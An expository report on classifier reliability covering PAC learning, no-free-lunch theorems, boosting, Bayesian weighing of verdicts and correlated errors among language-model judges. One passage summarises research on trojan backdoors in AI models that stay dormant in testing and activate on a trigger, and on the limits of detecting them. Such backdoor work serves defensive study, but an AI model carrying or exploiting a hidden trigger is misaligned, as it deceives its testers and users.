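# Weak and strong prediction in machine learning: why a classifier's verdict is evidence and not a guarantee

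## What a classifier's verdict says and what it does not

A classifier is a computer program that takes an input and outputs a category for it. In the simplest case there are two categories, as in a spam filter that labels each email "spam" or "not spam". Programmers can write the rules of such a filter by hand. In machine learning, they instead give a second program, the learner, a collection of examples labeled with the right answers, and the learner produces the classifier. The resulting classifier usually gives the right answer on most inputs of the kind its makers tested it on, but no test score guarantees that it will be right on every input.

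### A filter with three words

*A Few Useful Things to Know about Machine Learning* (Domingos) uses the example of a spam filter whose input is a list of zeros and ones, with a 1 for each dictionary word that appears in the email and a 0 for each that does not. If the dictionary contains only "free", "prize" and "invoice", an email becomes a string of three bits, and the eight possible strings make up the *input space*, the set of everything the classifier could receive. If an email is spam exactly when it contains both "free" and "prize", that rule is the *target predicate*, the yes-or-no property that the classifier has to recognise. The *input distribution* gives each string its probability of turning up in a particular mailbox.

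The learner receives a *training set*, say 200 emails from the mailbox with their correct labels. It chooses a function from its *hypothesis class*, the set of functions it can output. Suppose that emails with "prize" but not "free" make up 1% of the mail, and that none of the 200 is of this kind (the chance of that is 0.99²⁰⁰, about 13%). Then the rule "spam if it contains 'prize'" fits the examples as well as the true rule does, and the learner may output it instead.

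The *error rate* of a classifier is the probability that it is wrong on an input drawn from the distribution. For this filter, it is 1%. Developers estimate it by counting the filter's mistakes on a *test set* of labelled emails that were not used in training. Domingos warns that testing on the training data gives only "the illusion of success", since a program can do well there by memorising. But even a separate test set can miss the flaw. With 100 test emails, there is about a 37% chance that none are of the troublesome kind, in which case the filter gets a perfect score.

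A classifier's error rate depends on the distribution of its inputs. At a company that runs prize draws, where 40% of the mail contains "prize" without "free", the same filter has an error rate of 40% under the same definition of spam. Under the uniform distribution, which makes all eight strings equally likely, the error rate is 25%, because the filter is wrong on two of them.

### Four claims

People who discuss a classifier's output easily slide between four claims:

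1. This input probably has the property.
2. The classifier is right on most inputs.
3. The classifier is right on all inputs.
4. The object under judgment has a property that is itself about all of *that object's* inputs.

A classifier can be right on most inputs and still be wrong on a particular one. If 1% of the mail in a mailbox is spam, a filter that labels every email "not spam" has an error rate of 1%, but it misses every spam email and gives the owner no new information. Going from a claim about most inputs to a claim about all of them requires some notation. Only some of the objects being classified, such as programs and models, have inputs of their own, and people most often mistake a claim about those inputs for one of the other claims.

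### From most inputs to all of them

Write X for the input space, f for the target predicate, h for the classifier and D for the input distribution. *Weak prediction* is the claim that, for some small error rate ε,

Pr[h(x) = f(x)] ≥ 1 − ε, when x is drawn at random from D.

*Strong prediction* is the claim that

h(x) = f(x) for every x in X,

together with some ground for knowing it. The ground matters, because a filter might happen to be right on all eight strings without anyone being in a position to tell. X can also be a narrower domain than everything the program would accept, provided that somebody states it.

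Only the weak claim refers to a distribution. A strong predictor has an error rate of zero under every distribution on X. The converse also holds, as György, Lattimore and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Statistical Learning*, because the worst average loss over all distributions equals the worst loss at any single input. If h is wrong at even one x, its error rate is 100% under the distribution that puts all its probability on that x.

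The gap looks small with three bits, but with 100 bits there are 2¹⁰⁰ inputs, about 1.27 × 10³⁰. An error rate of 1% under the uniform distribution means about 1.3 × 10²⁸ of them are wrong, and an error rate of one in a million still means about 1.3 × 10²⁴. A machine that tried a billion inputs a second would need about 40 trillion years to try them all. Domingos gives the example of a learner with a million labelled examples of a yes-or-no function of 100 variables. The classes of the other 2¹⁰⁰ − 10⁶ inputs are unknown, and without some further assumption about the function, the learner can't predict them better than a coin flip. The functions people want to learn are far from arbitrary, however, and Domingos credits much of the field's success to quite general assumptions, such as that similar examples have similar classes.

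At the same error rate, a classifier can be wrong on more inputs when the distribution D is not uniform. Suppose D puts 99% of its probability on a million familiar inputs and spreads the remaining 1% over the rest. A classifier can then be wrong on all 2¹⁰⁰ − 10⁶ unfamiliar inputs and still have an error rate of 1%, because the error rate weights each input by its probability.

*Attention at Absolute Zero* (Mohsenvand, 2026) contains both kinds of claim, about trained networks of closely related design. The weak prediction, a very good one, concerns a network that picks the highest-priority item from a set. After training on sets of at most 16 items, it was right on at least 99.95% of sets at every size tested, up to 16,384 items. The strong prediction concerns a network that works beside a language model. The language model reads sentences such as "Maria Lopez is the mother of Tom Baker",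 and the network answers whether one person is an ancestor of another. Its trained layer amounts to a finite table, so two finite checks on its weights settle whether it is right for contexts of every size. All 23 trained layers that had learned the task passed, which proves them correct on a stated domain, where the family statements contain no cycles. The proof takes the language model's reading of each sentence as given, so it does not rule out wrong answers caused by a misreading.

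### When the object has inputs of its own

Suppose the classifier's input is a computer program and the property is termination, meaning that the program eventually stops whatever input it is given. *LLMs versus the Halting Problem* (Sultan, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues, 2026) tests language models on this task with 2,328 C programs from a software verification competition. The word "every" is now part of the property, since f(P) is yes when the program P stops on every input y.

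One illustration is a program that runs forever only when x is negative and y is zero. If x and y are random 32-bit integers, this happens about once in 8.6 billion tries. Almost every run stops, but the correct label is still "non-terminating". *CWM* (Copet, Carbonneaux and colleagues, 2025) notes that it is infeasible to run a program on every input to check that it always stops, and that no finite run shows that a program will never stop.

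The models still did well. GPT-5, a model from 2025, reached an F1 score of 0.98 on terminating programs and 0.97 on non-terminating ones (F1 combines the share of a model's positive answers that are right with the share of actual positives that it finds; 1 is perfect). This is weak prediction of a very demanding property, because termination concerns every possible run of a program, while the score shows only that GPT-5 is right about most programs in the collection. When GPT-5 outputs "terminates" for a new program, it gives a fallible answer to a question about infinitely many possible runs. No algorithm could answer that question correctly for all programs, since termination is undecidable, like every non-trivial property of what programs do (Rice's theorem).

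A classifier can give a correct verdict without a valid proof. For the answer "non-terminating", the competition also requires a witness, which is a graph of program states containing a cycle that the program can repeat forever. A separate checking program can usually validate a witness in under a second. It accepted one for only 41.4% of GPT-5's correct non-termination answers, and the rest had no valid proof. The competition penalizes the opposite mistake heavily, deducting 32 points for a false "terminates" and awarding 2 for a correct one, so one such error cancels sixteen correct answers. An answer of "unknown" loses no points, but GPT-5 gave it only 0.5% of the time.

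The same example works with trained models in place of programs. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes a trojan as a hidden backdoor in an AI model that stays dormant in normal testing and activates when a particular trigger appears in the input. "This model is clean" therefore means that no input activates hidden behaviour, and a model with an excellent error rate can fail that condition. Much of the US intelligence research programme covered in the report went into building trojan detectors. The more successful approach, trigger inversion, works backwards from the model to find the trigger. Finding a working trigger shows that the model is not clean, but failing to find one is much weaker evidence that it is clean. Reese and colleagues write that even after trying to remove a trojan, defenders cannot be certain that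 nothing remains. Trusting the supplier would not rule out exploitable weaknesses either, because some models acquire them without an attacker, by learning shortcuts such as associating cows with grass.

### Other meanings of "weak" and "strong"

"Weak prediction" and "strong prediction" are labels of convenience here, and three established uses of the same adjectives mean something else.

Boosting combines rough classifiers into an accurate one. In boosting, a weak learner need only do slightly better than guessing, while a strong learner can bring the error rate below any chosen ε greater than zero. Schapire (1990), in *The Strength of Weak Learnability*, proved that whatever is weakly learnable under all distributions is also strongly learnable. In this report's terms, even a strong learner delivers weak prediction. For 100-bit inputs under the uniform distribution, setting ε below 2⁻¹⁰⁰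 would mean no errors, but the definition lets the learner's running time grow as a power of 1/ε, which could mean 10³⁰ steps or more.

In complexity theory, functions can be weakly or strongly *predictable on average*. Blum, Furst and colleagues defined these terms in *Cryptographic Primitives Based on Hard Learning Problems*, and a recent survey, *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira, 2026), uses the same definitions. Both the target function and the input are chosen at random. Weak predictability means an advantage over guessing of 1/q(n), for some polynomial q in the input length n. Strong predictability requires an error rate of at most 1/q(n) for every polynomial q. For n = 100 and q(n) = n³, that is one in a million. Because the error is averaged over target functions as well as inputs, an algorithm can meet the strong definition and still fail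 completely on some target functions, as long as they are rare.

The third use is *weak-to-strong generalization*, a term from *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), in which "weak" and "strong" describe two models. Researchers fine-tune a more capable model on the outputs of a less capable one, and the student can surpass its teacher. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) gives the example of GPT-4, which outperforms the much smaller GPT-2 after training on GPT-2's labels. Researchers usually measure how much the student closes the performance gap between the weak teacher and a strong model trained on correct labels. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, two human researchers recovered 23% of this gap on a chat dataset, and a group of AI agents recovered 97%. These figures are averages, and even a student that closed the whole gap would only match the strong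 model trained on correct labels, which also makes mistakes.

### Predicates that only labels fix

The three-word filter had a written rule for what counts as spam, which real spam filters lack. For many tasks, nobody has such a rule. György and colleagues give image and speech recognition as cases where the data alone define the solution. For example, no definition of a cat picture determines the right answer for every grid of pixels. We can check the label on an ordinary photograph against the animal that was photographed, but most possible grids are pictures of nothing, and people will disagree about a smudged drawing or a half-melted snow cat.

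For such a task, strong prediction is hard to reach, and it also has no settled meaning until somebody stipulates what counts as "right on every image". If they choose the majority vote of a given panel, for instance, the claim is about the panel. Weak prediction is less affected, since it needs labels only for the inputs that turn up. Learning theorists call the framework for this situation agnostic learning. Goldberg and colleagues define it without assuming that any fixed function produced the labels, and they require the learner to do nearly as well as the best function in a given class, however good or bad that function is. By contrast, whether a program stops on all inputs does not depend on the annotators, so a label in the competition's collection can be wrong.

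### Four views of what to ask

Two classifiers with the same error rate can also differ in how easily users can foresee their mistakes. In *Predictable artificial intelligence*, Zhou, Casares and colleagues imagine six self-driving systems that all perform validly 62.5% of the time. One system's failures depend on how winding the road is, so a passenger can tell beforehand when to take another car, while another system fails in no simple pattern. Zhou, Casares and colleagues argue for "predictably valid" systems as an alternative to systems that are valid on average or proven valid for all inputs.

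People disagree about what a user should demand of a learned predictor, and their answers fall into four broad views. The statistical view is that learning from examples can guarantee at most a low error rate, with high probability, on inputs from the same source as the examples (the "probably approximately correct", or PAC, guarantee). The Bayesian view is that a verdict is evidence, which a person should weigh together with how common the property was to begin with. The exact-learning view, which György and colleagues defend for deductive reasoning, is that some tasks have a definite right answer for every well-formed input, and the goal should be to get every answer right. The checking view is that the predictor may err as long as something else checks its answers or withholds the doubtful ones.

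## The statistical view: being right on most inputs is what learning can promise

*A Theory of the Learnable* (Valiant, 1984) gave the statistical view its mathematical form. Valiant, a computer scientist, asked which concepts a machine could learn without anyone programming them in. He assumed that the learner receives random examples of a concept, with frequencies that are fixed but unknown to it. The learner can also query an "oracle", such as a human expert, about whether a particular item is an example.

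On Valiant's definition, a class of concepts is learnable if a single algorithm works for every concept in the class and for all possible frequencies. In a feasible number of steps, and with probability at least 1 − 1/h, it must output a recognition program that never answers "yes" wrongly and misses at most a fraction 1/h of the examples that nature supplies. The user chooses h. With h = 100, the algorithm has at least a 99% chance of producing a program that misses at most 1% of the examples. (Valiant also allowed for versions with mistakes in both directions.)

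Valiant uses an urn to illustrate why anyone would settle for this. The urn holds a vast number of marbles of S different types, and a small sample may not include every type, since some may be extremely rare. But after 2h(S + ln h) draws, the probability is greater than 1 − 1/h that the types missing from the sample make up less than 1/h of the urn. For ten types and h = 100, that is about 2,900 draws, however many marbles the urn holds. The sample may still miss several types, but later draws will rarely produce any of them.

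Valiant also had a more philosophical reason. Suppose one robot in a population has a program for recognising elephants. If the program has a suitably simple form, the robot can teach the others by saying "elephant" whenever one appears. Valiant requires teacher and learner to agree on "an overwhelming fraction of only the natural inputs" and treats their behaviour on unnatural inputs as irrelevant. He suggests that thought experiments about unnatural situations may be meaningless.

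### How many examples are enough

Later authors simplified the setting, and the central result now has a four-line proof. Kearns and Vazirani's textbook chapter *Occam's Razor* contains a version of it. In the simplified setting, a finite hypothesis class H contains the target predicate f. The learner receives m labelled examples, drawn independently from the input distribution D, and outputs any function in H that agrees with all of them.

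1. Call a function in H "bad" if its error rate is above ε. A bad function agrees with f on one random input with probability less than 1 − ε.
2. The examples are independent, so a given bad function agrees with all m of them with probability less than (1 − ε)ᵐ. This is at most e^(−εm), because 1 − ε is never more than e^(−ε).
3. There are at most |H| bad functions. The probability that at least one of them agrees with the whole sample is at most the sum of their separate probabilities, and so at most |H|e^(−εm).
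4. The learner can output a bad function only if one has survived in this way. To keep the chance of that at or below δ, set |H|e^(−εm) ≤ δ and take logarithms:

m ≥ (1/ε)(ln|H| + ln(1/δ)).

The PAC guarantee for a finite class is that, with at least that many examples, the learner's output has an error rate of at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ.

Suppose H consists of the 2¹⁰⁰ classifiers that can be described in 100 bits, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.001. Then ln|H| is about 69.3 and ln(1/δ) is about 6.9. Dividing their sum, 76.2, by ε gives about 7,600 examples. The formula doesn't include the size of the input space, so the number is the same for three-word emails and million-pixel photographs. Raising the confidence by lowering δ to one in a million adds only about 690 examples, but raising the accuracy by lowering ε to 0.1% multiplies the total by ten.

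The rule for the three-word spam filter, "free" and "prize", is a conjunction, meaning a list of words that must be present or absent. There are 3ⁿ conjunctions over n words, because each word can be required, forbidden or ignored. For three words that makes 27, and the formula gives a sample size of 1,021 emails at the same ε and δ. But the filter that looks only for "prize" had an error rate of exactly 1%, so it counts as a success when ε = 0.01. Counting it as a failure would require a smaller ε.

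The proof depends on H being small relative to the sample. A learner could store every example in a table and answer "no" to everything else. Such a table always agrees with the sample, but Kearns and Vazirani note that nobody would expect it to predict anything. A table of m examples with n-bit inputs takes m(n + 1) bits, so the class of possible tables grows faster than the sample, and no m satisfies the inequality.

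Large neural networks have a milder form of the same problem. A network with a billion adjustable 16-bit numbers belongs to a class of up to 2^(16 billion) functions. According to the formula, about 1.1 trillion examples are enough for a class of that size. Networks often do well with far fewer, and this theorem does not explain why.

The assumption that H contains the target is also strong. Agnostic learning drops it, and a standard bound then shows that (2/ε²)ln(2|H|/δ) examples are enough to come within ε of the best function in H. In the 2¹⁰⁰ case, that is about 1.5 million examples.

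### What "probably" and "approximately" range over

The two words refer to different random events. "Probably" is about the draw of the training sample. If a thousand teams each collected their own 7,600 examples and trained their own classifier, on average at most one would end up with an error rate above 1%. Once a team has its classifier, the error rate is a fixed number, and the guarantee does not help the team find out whether that number is above 1%.

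"Approximately" refers to future inputs drawn from D. For each of the other 999 teams, at most 1% of new inputs, weighted by how often they occur, get a wrong answer. The guarantee does not identify those inputs. Valiant used the single parameter h for both probabilities to keep his results simple, and remarked that two separate parameters would be more precise.

The guarantee holds for every target predicate f in H and every distribution D, not just for most of them, provided that the training examples and future inputs come from the same D.

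### No free lunch

A cautious learner might refuse to rule out any function. An input space with |X| members has 2^|X| yes-or-no functions, and with ε = 0.01 the formula then requires more than 69 examples per possible input, which is useless. A cleverer proof would not help much, as an example from *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) shows. The task is to predict which bowls of oatmeal are tasty from three yes-or-no features (temperature, colour and smell). There are eight kinds of bowl, and the learner has tasted six. The other two can be labelled in four ways. Whatever the learner predicts, it is right about both bowls in one of the four cases, about one bowl in two cases and about neither in the last, so every algorithm has an average error of one half on these bowls.

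David Wolpert, who published the early theorems of this kind in the 1990s, concluded that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average. On that reading, a developer who tests several models on held-out data and keeps the best has no more formal justification than one who keeps the worst. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reject this conclusion, and their objection seems right. Averaging over all possible labellings treats them as equally likely, which amounts to assuming that the label of every untasted bowl is a coin flip, and no algorithm can learn if that is true. Wolpert put the burden of proof on those who believe the world is more regular, and Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that he must justify his own assumption of a uniform distribution.

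They keep a weaker claim, which involves no averaging over worlds, that every algorithm working from data alone does badly on some task where another algorithm does well. In a textbook version they cite, the learner receives examples of at most half the possible inputs, and on some task its expected error rate is at least 1/4, although another algorithm makes no errors there.

To see why, suppose all inputs are equally likely. For any input missing from the sample, the target predicates can be paired so that the two in each pair differ only on that input. Both produce the same training data, so the learner makes the same guess on that input for both and is wrong for one of them. Averaged over all targets, it is therefore wrong half the time on each missing input. Since at least half of all inputs are missing, its average error is at least one quarter, and its error on the worst target is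 at least that high.

What a learner gets right outside its sample depends partly on the choice of H. When people know a task only through data, correctness on every input would require H to contain exactly the right function and the examples to rule out every other function in H. The data cannot establish that H contains the right function, so holders of the statistical view think correctness everywhere is the wrong thing to ask for in such tasks. Sterkenburg and Grünwald describe standard algorithms as taking two inputs, the data and a model (their word for a hypothesis class), and they think it reasonable to demand that an algorithm do as well as possible relative to the model. By that standard, choosing the function with the fewest training errors is better than choosing the one with the most.

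The argument is weaker when someone knows the right class of functions for reasons other than the data. A few well-chosen examples may then rule out every function in the class but one, which makes exact learning possible.

### Boosting

Within the statistical view, boosting can produce a classifier that is correct on every point of a finite set. Boosting turns a learner that barely beats guessing into an accurate one. Kearns and Valiant asked in the late 1980s whether this could be done. *Some Weak Learning Results* (Helmbold and Warmuth, 1992) allows the weak learner to do no better than guessing on most runs, as long as its chance of success does not shrink too quickly as the problem grows.

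Running a weak learner many times on the same distribution and letting the resulting rules vote can fail, because the rules may all be wrong on the same inputs, and then their vote is wrong too. Schapire credits Kearns with this convincing argument. The methods of Schapire and Freund change the distribution between runs.

In AdaBoost, the best-known method, each training example carries a weight. Suppose there are ten examples, each with a weight of 1/10, and the first rule is wrong on three. AdaBoost raises the weights of those three to 1/6 each, so that they add up to one half, and lowers the other seven to 1/14 each. On the new weights the first rule does no better than a coin flip, so the weak learner has to return a different one. After T rounds the rules vote, and the more accurate ones count for more. If every rule has a weighted error of at most 1/2 − γ, the vote is wrong on at most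 a fraction e^(−2γ²T) of the training examples. With 7,600 examples and rules with a weighted error of 40% (γ = 0.1), about 450 rounds bring this fraction below 1/7,600, so the vote makes no training errors. *A Theory of Multiclass Boosting* (2011) describes AdaBoost as a practical approximation to Freund's earlier boost-by-majority algorithm, which is optimal in a certain sense.

A result from game theory explains why a perfect vote must exist. Fix a finite set of points with their correct labels, and imagine a game in which one player picks a point and the other picks a rule. The rule player wins if the rule is right at that point. Suppose that for every distribution over the points, some rule is right with probability at least 1/2 + γ. Then however the point player randomises, the rule player has a good reply. John von Neumann's minimax theorem implies that, in a finite game of this kind,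 it makes no difference which player has to reveal a random strategy first:

min over P of max over h of Pr[h(x) = f(x), x drawn from P] = max over Q of min over x of Pr[h(x) = f(x), h drawn from Q].

Here P is a distribution over points and Q is a distribution over rules. The left side is at least 1/2 + γ by assumption, so the right side is too. This means a single mixture Q gives more than half its weight to correct rules at every point in the set. A vote of the rules weighted by Q is therefore correct at every point.

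The spam filter gives a small example with three rules: "spam if it contains 'free'", "spam if it contains 'prize'" and "never spam". Each rule is wrong on some emails, but at least two of the three are right on each of the eight possible strings. So under any distribution, at least one rule is right with probability 2/3 or more, and a majority vote of the three is right on all eight strings.

In that example, the finite set was the entire input space, and finding the vote required all eight labels. A learner has labels only for its sample. AdaBoost can raise an example's weight only if it can check whether the current rule got that example wrong, so the argument covers only the training points. In the earlier spam example, none of the 200 training emails contained "prize" without "free". The single rule "spam if it contains 'prize'" is right on all of them under any weighting, so boosting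 can stop there and output the flawed filter.

The PAC bound also applies to the vote's error on unseen emails, with |H| replaced by |B|ᵀ, the maximum number of different votes among T rules from a base class B. Suppose the dictionary has 100 words and the rule for spam is still "free" and "prize". The base class can be 202 rules, two for each word (spam if present, spam if absent) plus "always" and "never". A vote of about 210 rules is enough to fit the sample. With about 112,000 emails, nearly ten times what a learner restricted to conjunctions would need, the bound guarantees an error rate of at most 1% with 99.9% probability.

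### Is the guarantee circular?

All of this requires the examples and the future inputs to be independent draws from one unchanging distribution (independent and identically distributed, or "i.i.d."). The second step of the proof multiplies probabilities across examples, which requires independence, and the error rate is defined over the distribution the examples came from. An old worry is that nobody can tell from the data whether this assumption holds. Kim and Kang (2026) take this worry further than most in *Machine Learning Beyond Statistical Consistency for Hybrid AI*.

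For Kim and Kang, a machine has learned something about the world only if it can prove it from mathematical axioms, definitions and the record of what has been observed. The i.i.d. assumption concerns all data, including data that do not exist yet, so no finite record implies it, and it can enter the proof only as an extra axiom. They add that the PAC guarantee then follows whatever the record contains, so in their view the data do not help justify it. Learning theorists also have weaker assumptions, such as Markov conditions, which allow each item to depend on the one before, but Kim and Kang regard these as extra axioms too.

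They also make a stronger objection, that the reasoning is circular, but they apply it only to learning the true probability of an event. Suppose a machine forecasts rain with probability 0.3, and it rains. The true probability could have been 0.3, 0.5 or 0.9, so the outcome does not show whether the forecast was correct. Counting the machine's errors requires knowing on which days the true probability was 0.3, which is what the machine was supposed to learn. The i.i.d. assumption fills the gap by stipulating that the probability is the same every day.

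The first charge is correct, because any record of past mail is consistent with tomorrow's mail being completely different. The circularity charge applies much more narrowly. A mailbox owner can see whether the filter got an email wrong, so counting the mistakes doesn't require knowing a hidden probability. Even for true probabilities, the proof has a questionable step, from the premise that the target is PAC learnable to the conclusion that the machine can compute its own error. The definition that Kim and Kang use requires only that the error be low with high probability, and a learner can meet it without being able to compute the error.

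Statisticians reply that the guarantee was always conditional. If the draws are i.i.d., the error rate is probably low, and having a premise is not a flaw in a theorem. Sterkenburg and Grünwald, who wrote before Kim and Kang and were concerned with the choice of model, give a general version of this reply. They argue that a learning method needs assumptions that suit the case at hand and that somebody has to defend there, rather than a universal principle that the world is suited to induction. Kim and Kang also acknowledge the "immense practical utility" of PAC learning.

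The only domain in which they show that a machine can meet their own standard is a finite collection of all the sentences that people have used up to some date, where a sentence's probability is its frequency in the collection. They leave sentences that nobody has used yet as an open problem. A machine that can handle only what is already on record resembles the lookup table that Kearns and Vazirani dismissed, whereas the purpose of learning was to handle new cases.

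People can also sometimes make the assumption true themselves. A company that picks its training emails at random from an archive knows that the draws are random, and the PAC guarantee then holds for further random draws from that archive. Conformal prediction, which attaches a set of possible labels to each input, needs only the slightly weaker assumption that the order of the data carries no information. Data can also be evidence against the assumption, for instance if the share of spam jumps from 10% to 60% halfway through the record. But random sampling from an archive does not ensure that next month's mail will resemble the archive, and a resemblance is even less likely if the senders know about the filter.

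## The Bayesian view: a verdict is evidence to be weighed

A classifier's error rate describes how it does over many inputs. How likely a single flagged email is to be spam depends partly on how much of the mail is spam. Bayesians therefore treat a verdict as one piece of evidence and combine it with the *base rate*, which is how common the property is among all inputs.

Suppose one input in 1,000 has some property. A classifier outputs "yes" for 99% of the inputs that have it (the detection rate) and for 1% of the inputs that lack it (the false-alarm rate). Among a million inputs, 1,000 have the property, and the classifier detects 990 of them. It also raises 9,990 false alarms among the other 999,000. So 990 of its 10,980 positive verdicts are right, or about 9%. The 99% detection rate is the share of inputs with the property that the classifier detects, though many people expect about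 99% of its positive verdicts to be right.

### Odds and the likelihood ratio

Write H for the hypothesis that the input has the property and E for the verdict. Bayes' rule gives

P(H | E) = P(E | H) P(H) / P(E),

and the same formula holds for the hypothesis that the input lacks the property, with the same P(E) at the bottom. Dividing one equation by the other removes P(E):

P(H | E) / P(not H | E) = [P(H) / P(not H)] × [P(E | H) / P(E | not H)].

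The odds of a hypothesis are its probability divided by the probability that it is false, so the equation means that the posterior odds equal the prior odds times the *likelihood ratio*. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the verdict is when the property holds than when it does not. For a positive verdict here, it is 99%/1% = 99. The prior odds are 1 to 999, so the posterior odds are 99 to 999, and the posterior probability is 9%.

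A program that always answers "no" has a lower error rate here than the classifier (0.1% against 1%), but its verdict has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it leaves the probability of the property unchanged. A positive verdict from the classifier makes the property 90 times more probable.

A negative verdict has a likelihood ratio of 1%/99%, or 1/99. It lowers the probability that an input has the property from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 99,000, which is low enough to ignore for most purposes. Across a billion inputs, however, a million have the property, and the classifier misses 10,000 of them. Someone who needs to find every positive therefore can't rely on its negative verdicts.

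### Weight of evidence

The statistician I. J. Good made "weight of evidence" a technical term for the logarithm of the factor by which evidence multiplies the odds. He gave much of the credit to Alan Turing, having been Turing's main statistical assistant in 1941. Good (1979) recounts in *A. M. Turing's Statistical Work in World War II* that Turing introduced the "factor in favour of a hypothesis" for codebreaking. Turing measured its logarithm in "bans" and "decibans", named after the town of Banbury, where printers produced the sheets for recording them. The philosopher C. S. Peirce had already used the phrase "weight of evidence" in 1878, and *J. B. S. Haldane's Contribution to the Bayes Factor Hypothesis Test* (2015) traces likelihood ratios as a measure of evidence back to Johann Lambert in 1760.

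A factor's weight in decibans is ten times its base-10 logarithm. A positive verdict with a factor of 99 has a weight of almost exactly 20 decibans, and prior odds of 1 to 999 are about −30 decibans. Adding the two gives about −10, or odds of about 1 to 10. I. J. Good thought that one deciban, a factor of about 5/4, was roughly the smallest change in evidence that people can perceive.

In *Weight of Evidence*, Good also argued that the logarithm of the likelihood ratio is the only suitable measure. The weight of a piece of evidence should depend only on how probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true and how probable it is if the hypothesis is false. The final probability of the hypothesis should depend only on that weight and the initial probability. The weight must then be an increasing function of the likelihood ratio. If the weights of separate pieces of evidence must also add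 up, that function must be the logarithm, apart from the choice of unit.

Turing noticed that the expected factor in favour of a false hypothesis is exactly 1. For an input without the property, the classifier produces a factor of 99 with probability 1% and a factor of 1/99 with probability 99%, so the expected factor is 0.99 + 0.01 = 1. If the stated error rates are correct, evidence can therefore multiply the odds of a false hypothesis by 99 or more in at most one case in 99, so strongly misleading verdicts are possible but rare.

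### A second opinion

Suppose a second classifier with the same error rates also answers "yes". If the two classifiers' errors are independent, both among inputs that have the property and among inputs that lack it, the factors multiply. The posterior odds are 99 × 99 to 999, or a probability of about 91%. In decibans, the second "yes" adds 20 to −10, giving +10.

If the second classifier copies the first, it outputs "yes" whenever the first does, whether or not the input has the property. The likelihood ratio of the second verdict, given the first, is therefore 1, and the probability stays at 9%.

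Most real pairs of classifiers lie somewhere between these extremes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula for the probability that two models both accept the same false claim. If their false-alarm rates are p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the probability is

p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂)).

With two rates of 1%, the first term is 0.01% and the square root is 0.99%, so even a small ρ makes the second term larger. The table applies the formula to the example and assumes the same correlation among inputs that have the property.

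| Correlation between errors | Chance that both raise a false alarm | Probability of the property after two positives |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 0.01% | 91% |
| 0.1 | 0.11% | 47% |
| 0.25 | 0.26% | 28% |
| 0.5 | 0.5% | 16% |
| 1 (a copy) | 1% | 9% |

### How correlated are different models?

Studies from 2025 and 2026, mostly of language models, repeatedly found a lot of shared error. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked randomly among three wrong options. More accurate models agreed more in their errors, even when different companies had built them. This is a problem because accurate models are the ones people most want to combine. *Do Large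 Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports 87% agreement among wrong answers. In that study, a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, expressed the loss as a number of independent votes. If the errors of k judges have an average correlation r, the judges are equivalent to about k/(1 + (k − 1)r) independent ones. Kohli had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, with the majority of 100 human annotators as the standard. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to 2.2 independent judges, and adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise that number above 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges with the same individual accuracy would have been right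 99.99% of the time. The sentences were often ambiguous, and single judges erred about a third of the time, so the figures may not apply to classifiers that are wrong on 1% of inputs.

Adding more judges hardly helps. Li, Yu and Li (2026) found in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* that 32 models on similar tasks were still worth only about two votes by this kind of measure. A panel worth few votes can still be useful. In *SynthAVE* (2026), which concerns product data, a panel of 21 judges was worth about 2.6 votes but outperformed every individual judge. Li, Yu and Li also improved small panels by replacing one or two of the strongest members with weaker models whose errors overlapped less.

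A common remedy is to get the second opinion from another developer's model. Gorbett and colleagues tested this on 15 open-weight models by training simple classifiers, called probes, on the models' internal activity. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Each model's error rate also mattered, and a partner's lower accuracy can cancel the benefit of its greater independence.

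Asking the same model again helps even less. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, collected 174,384 yes-or-no votes from 28 models and found that repeated answers from one model were nearly copies of each other. For models from different families, they estimated a correlation of about 0.6 between the underlying scores assumed to produce the votes (this is usually higher than the correlation between the errors). By their formula, if each judge is right 80% of the time and this correlation is 0.6, a majority vote of infinitely many judges is still wrong about 14% of the time.

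Correlations between pairs can also understate how often a whole group fails together. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) gave 67 models 330 mathematics problems. All 67 failed on the same 17 problems, or 5.2%, while a standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%. Seventeen is a small count, but Chen also proves that pairwise correlations can't determine how often all the models fail together, so a Bayesian needs data on unanimous verdicts to weigh one.

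Gorbett and colleagues found a way to detect some shared errors without labels. They give two models a pair of opposite claims, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72". If both models accept both claims, they share an error, whichever claim is true. The test misses cases where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, so it is weakest for models that have learned to be consistent.

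### From scores to probabilities

Many classifiers output a score between 0 and 1 instead of "yes" or "no". The score is *calibrated* if, among inputs with a score of p, a fraction p have the property. A calibrated score already includes the base rate, so multiplying it in again would count it twice.

Developers can turn an uncalibrated score into a probability using labelled examples kept out of training. They group the examples by score and count how many in each group have the property. If 700 of 1,000 examples with scores near 0.9 have it, new inputs with similar scores get a probability of 0.7. Developers often require that a higher score never maps to a lower probability, which preserves the ranking of the inputs.

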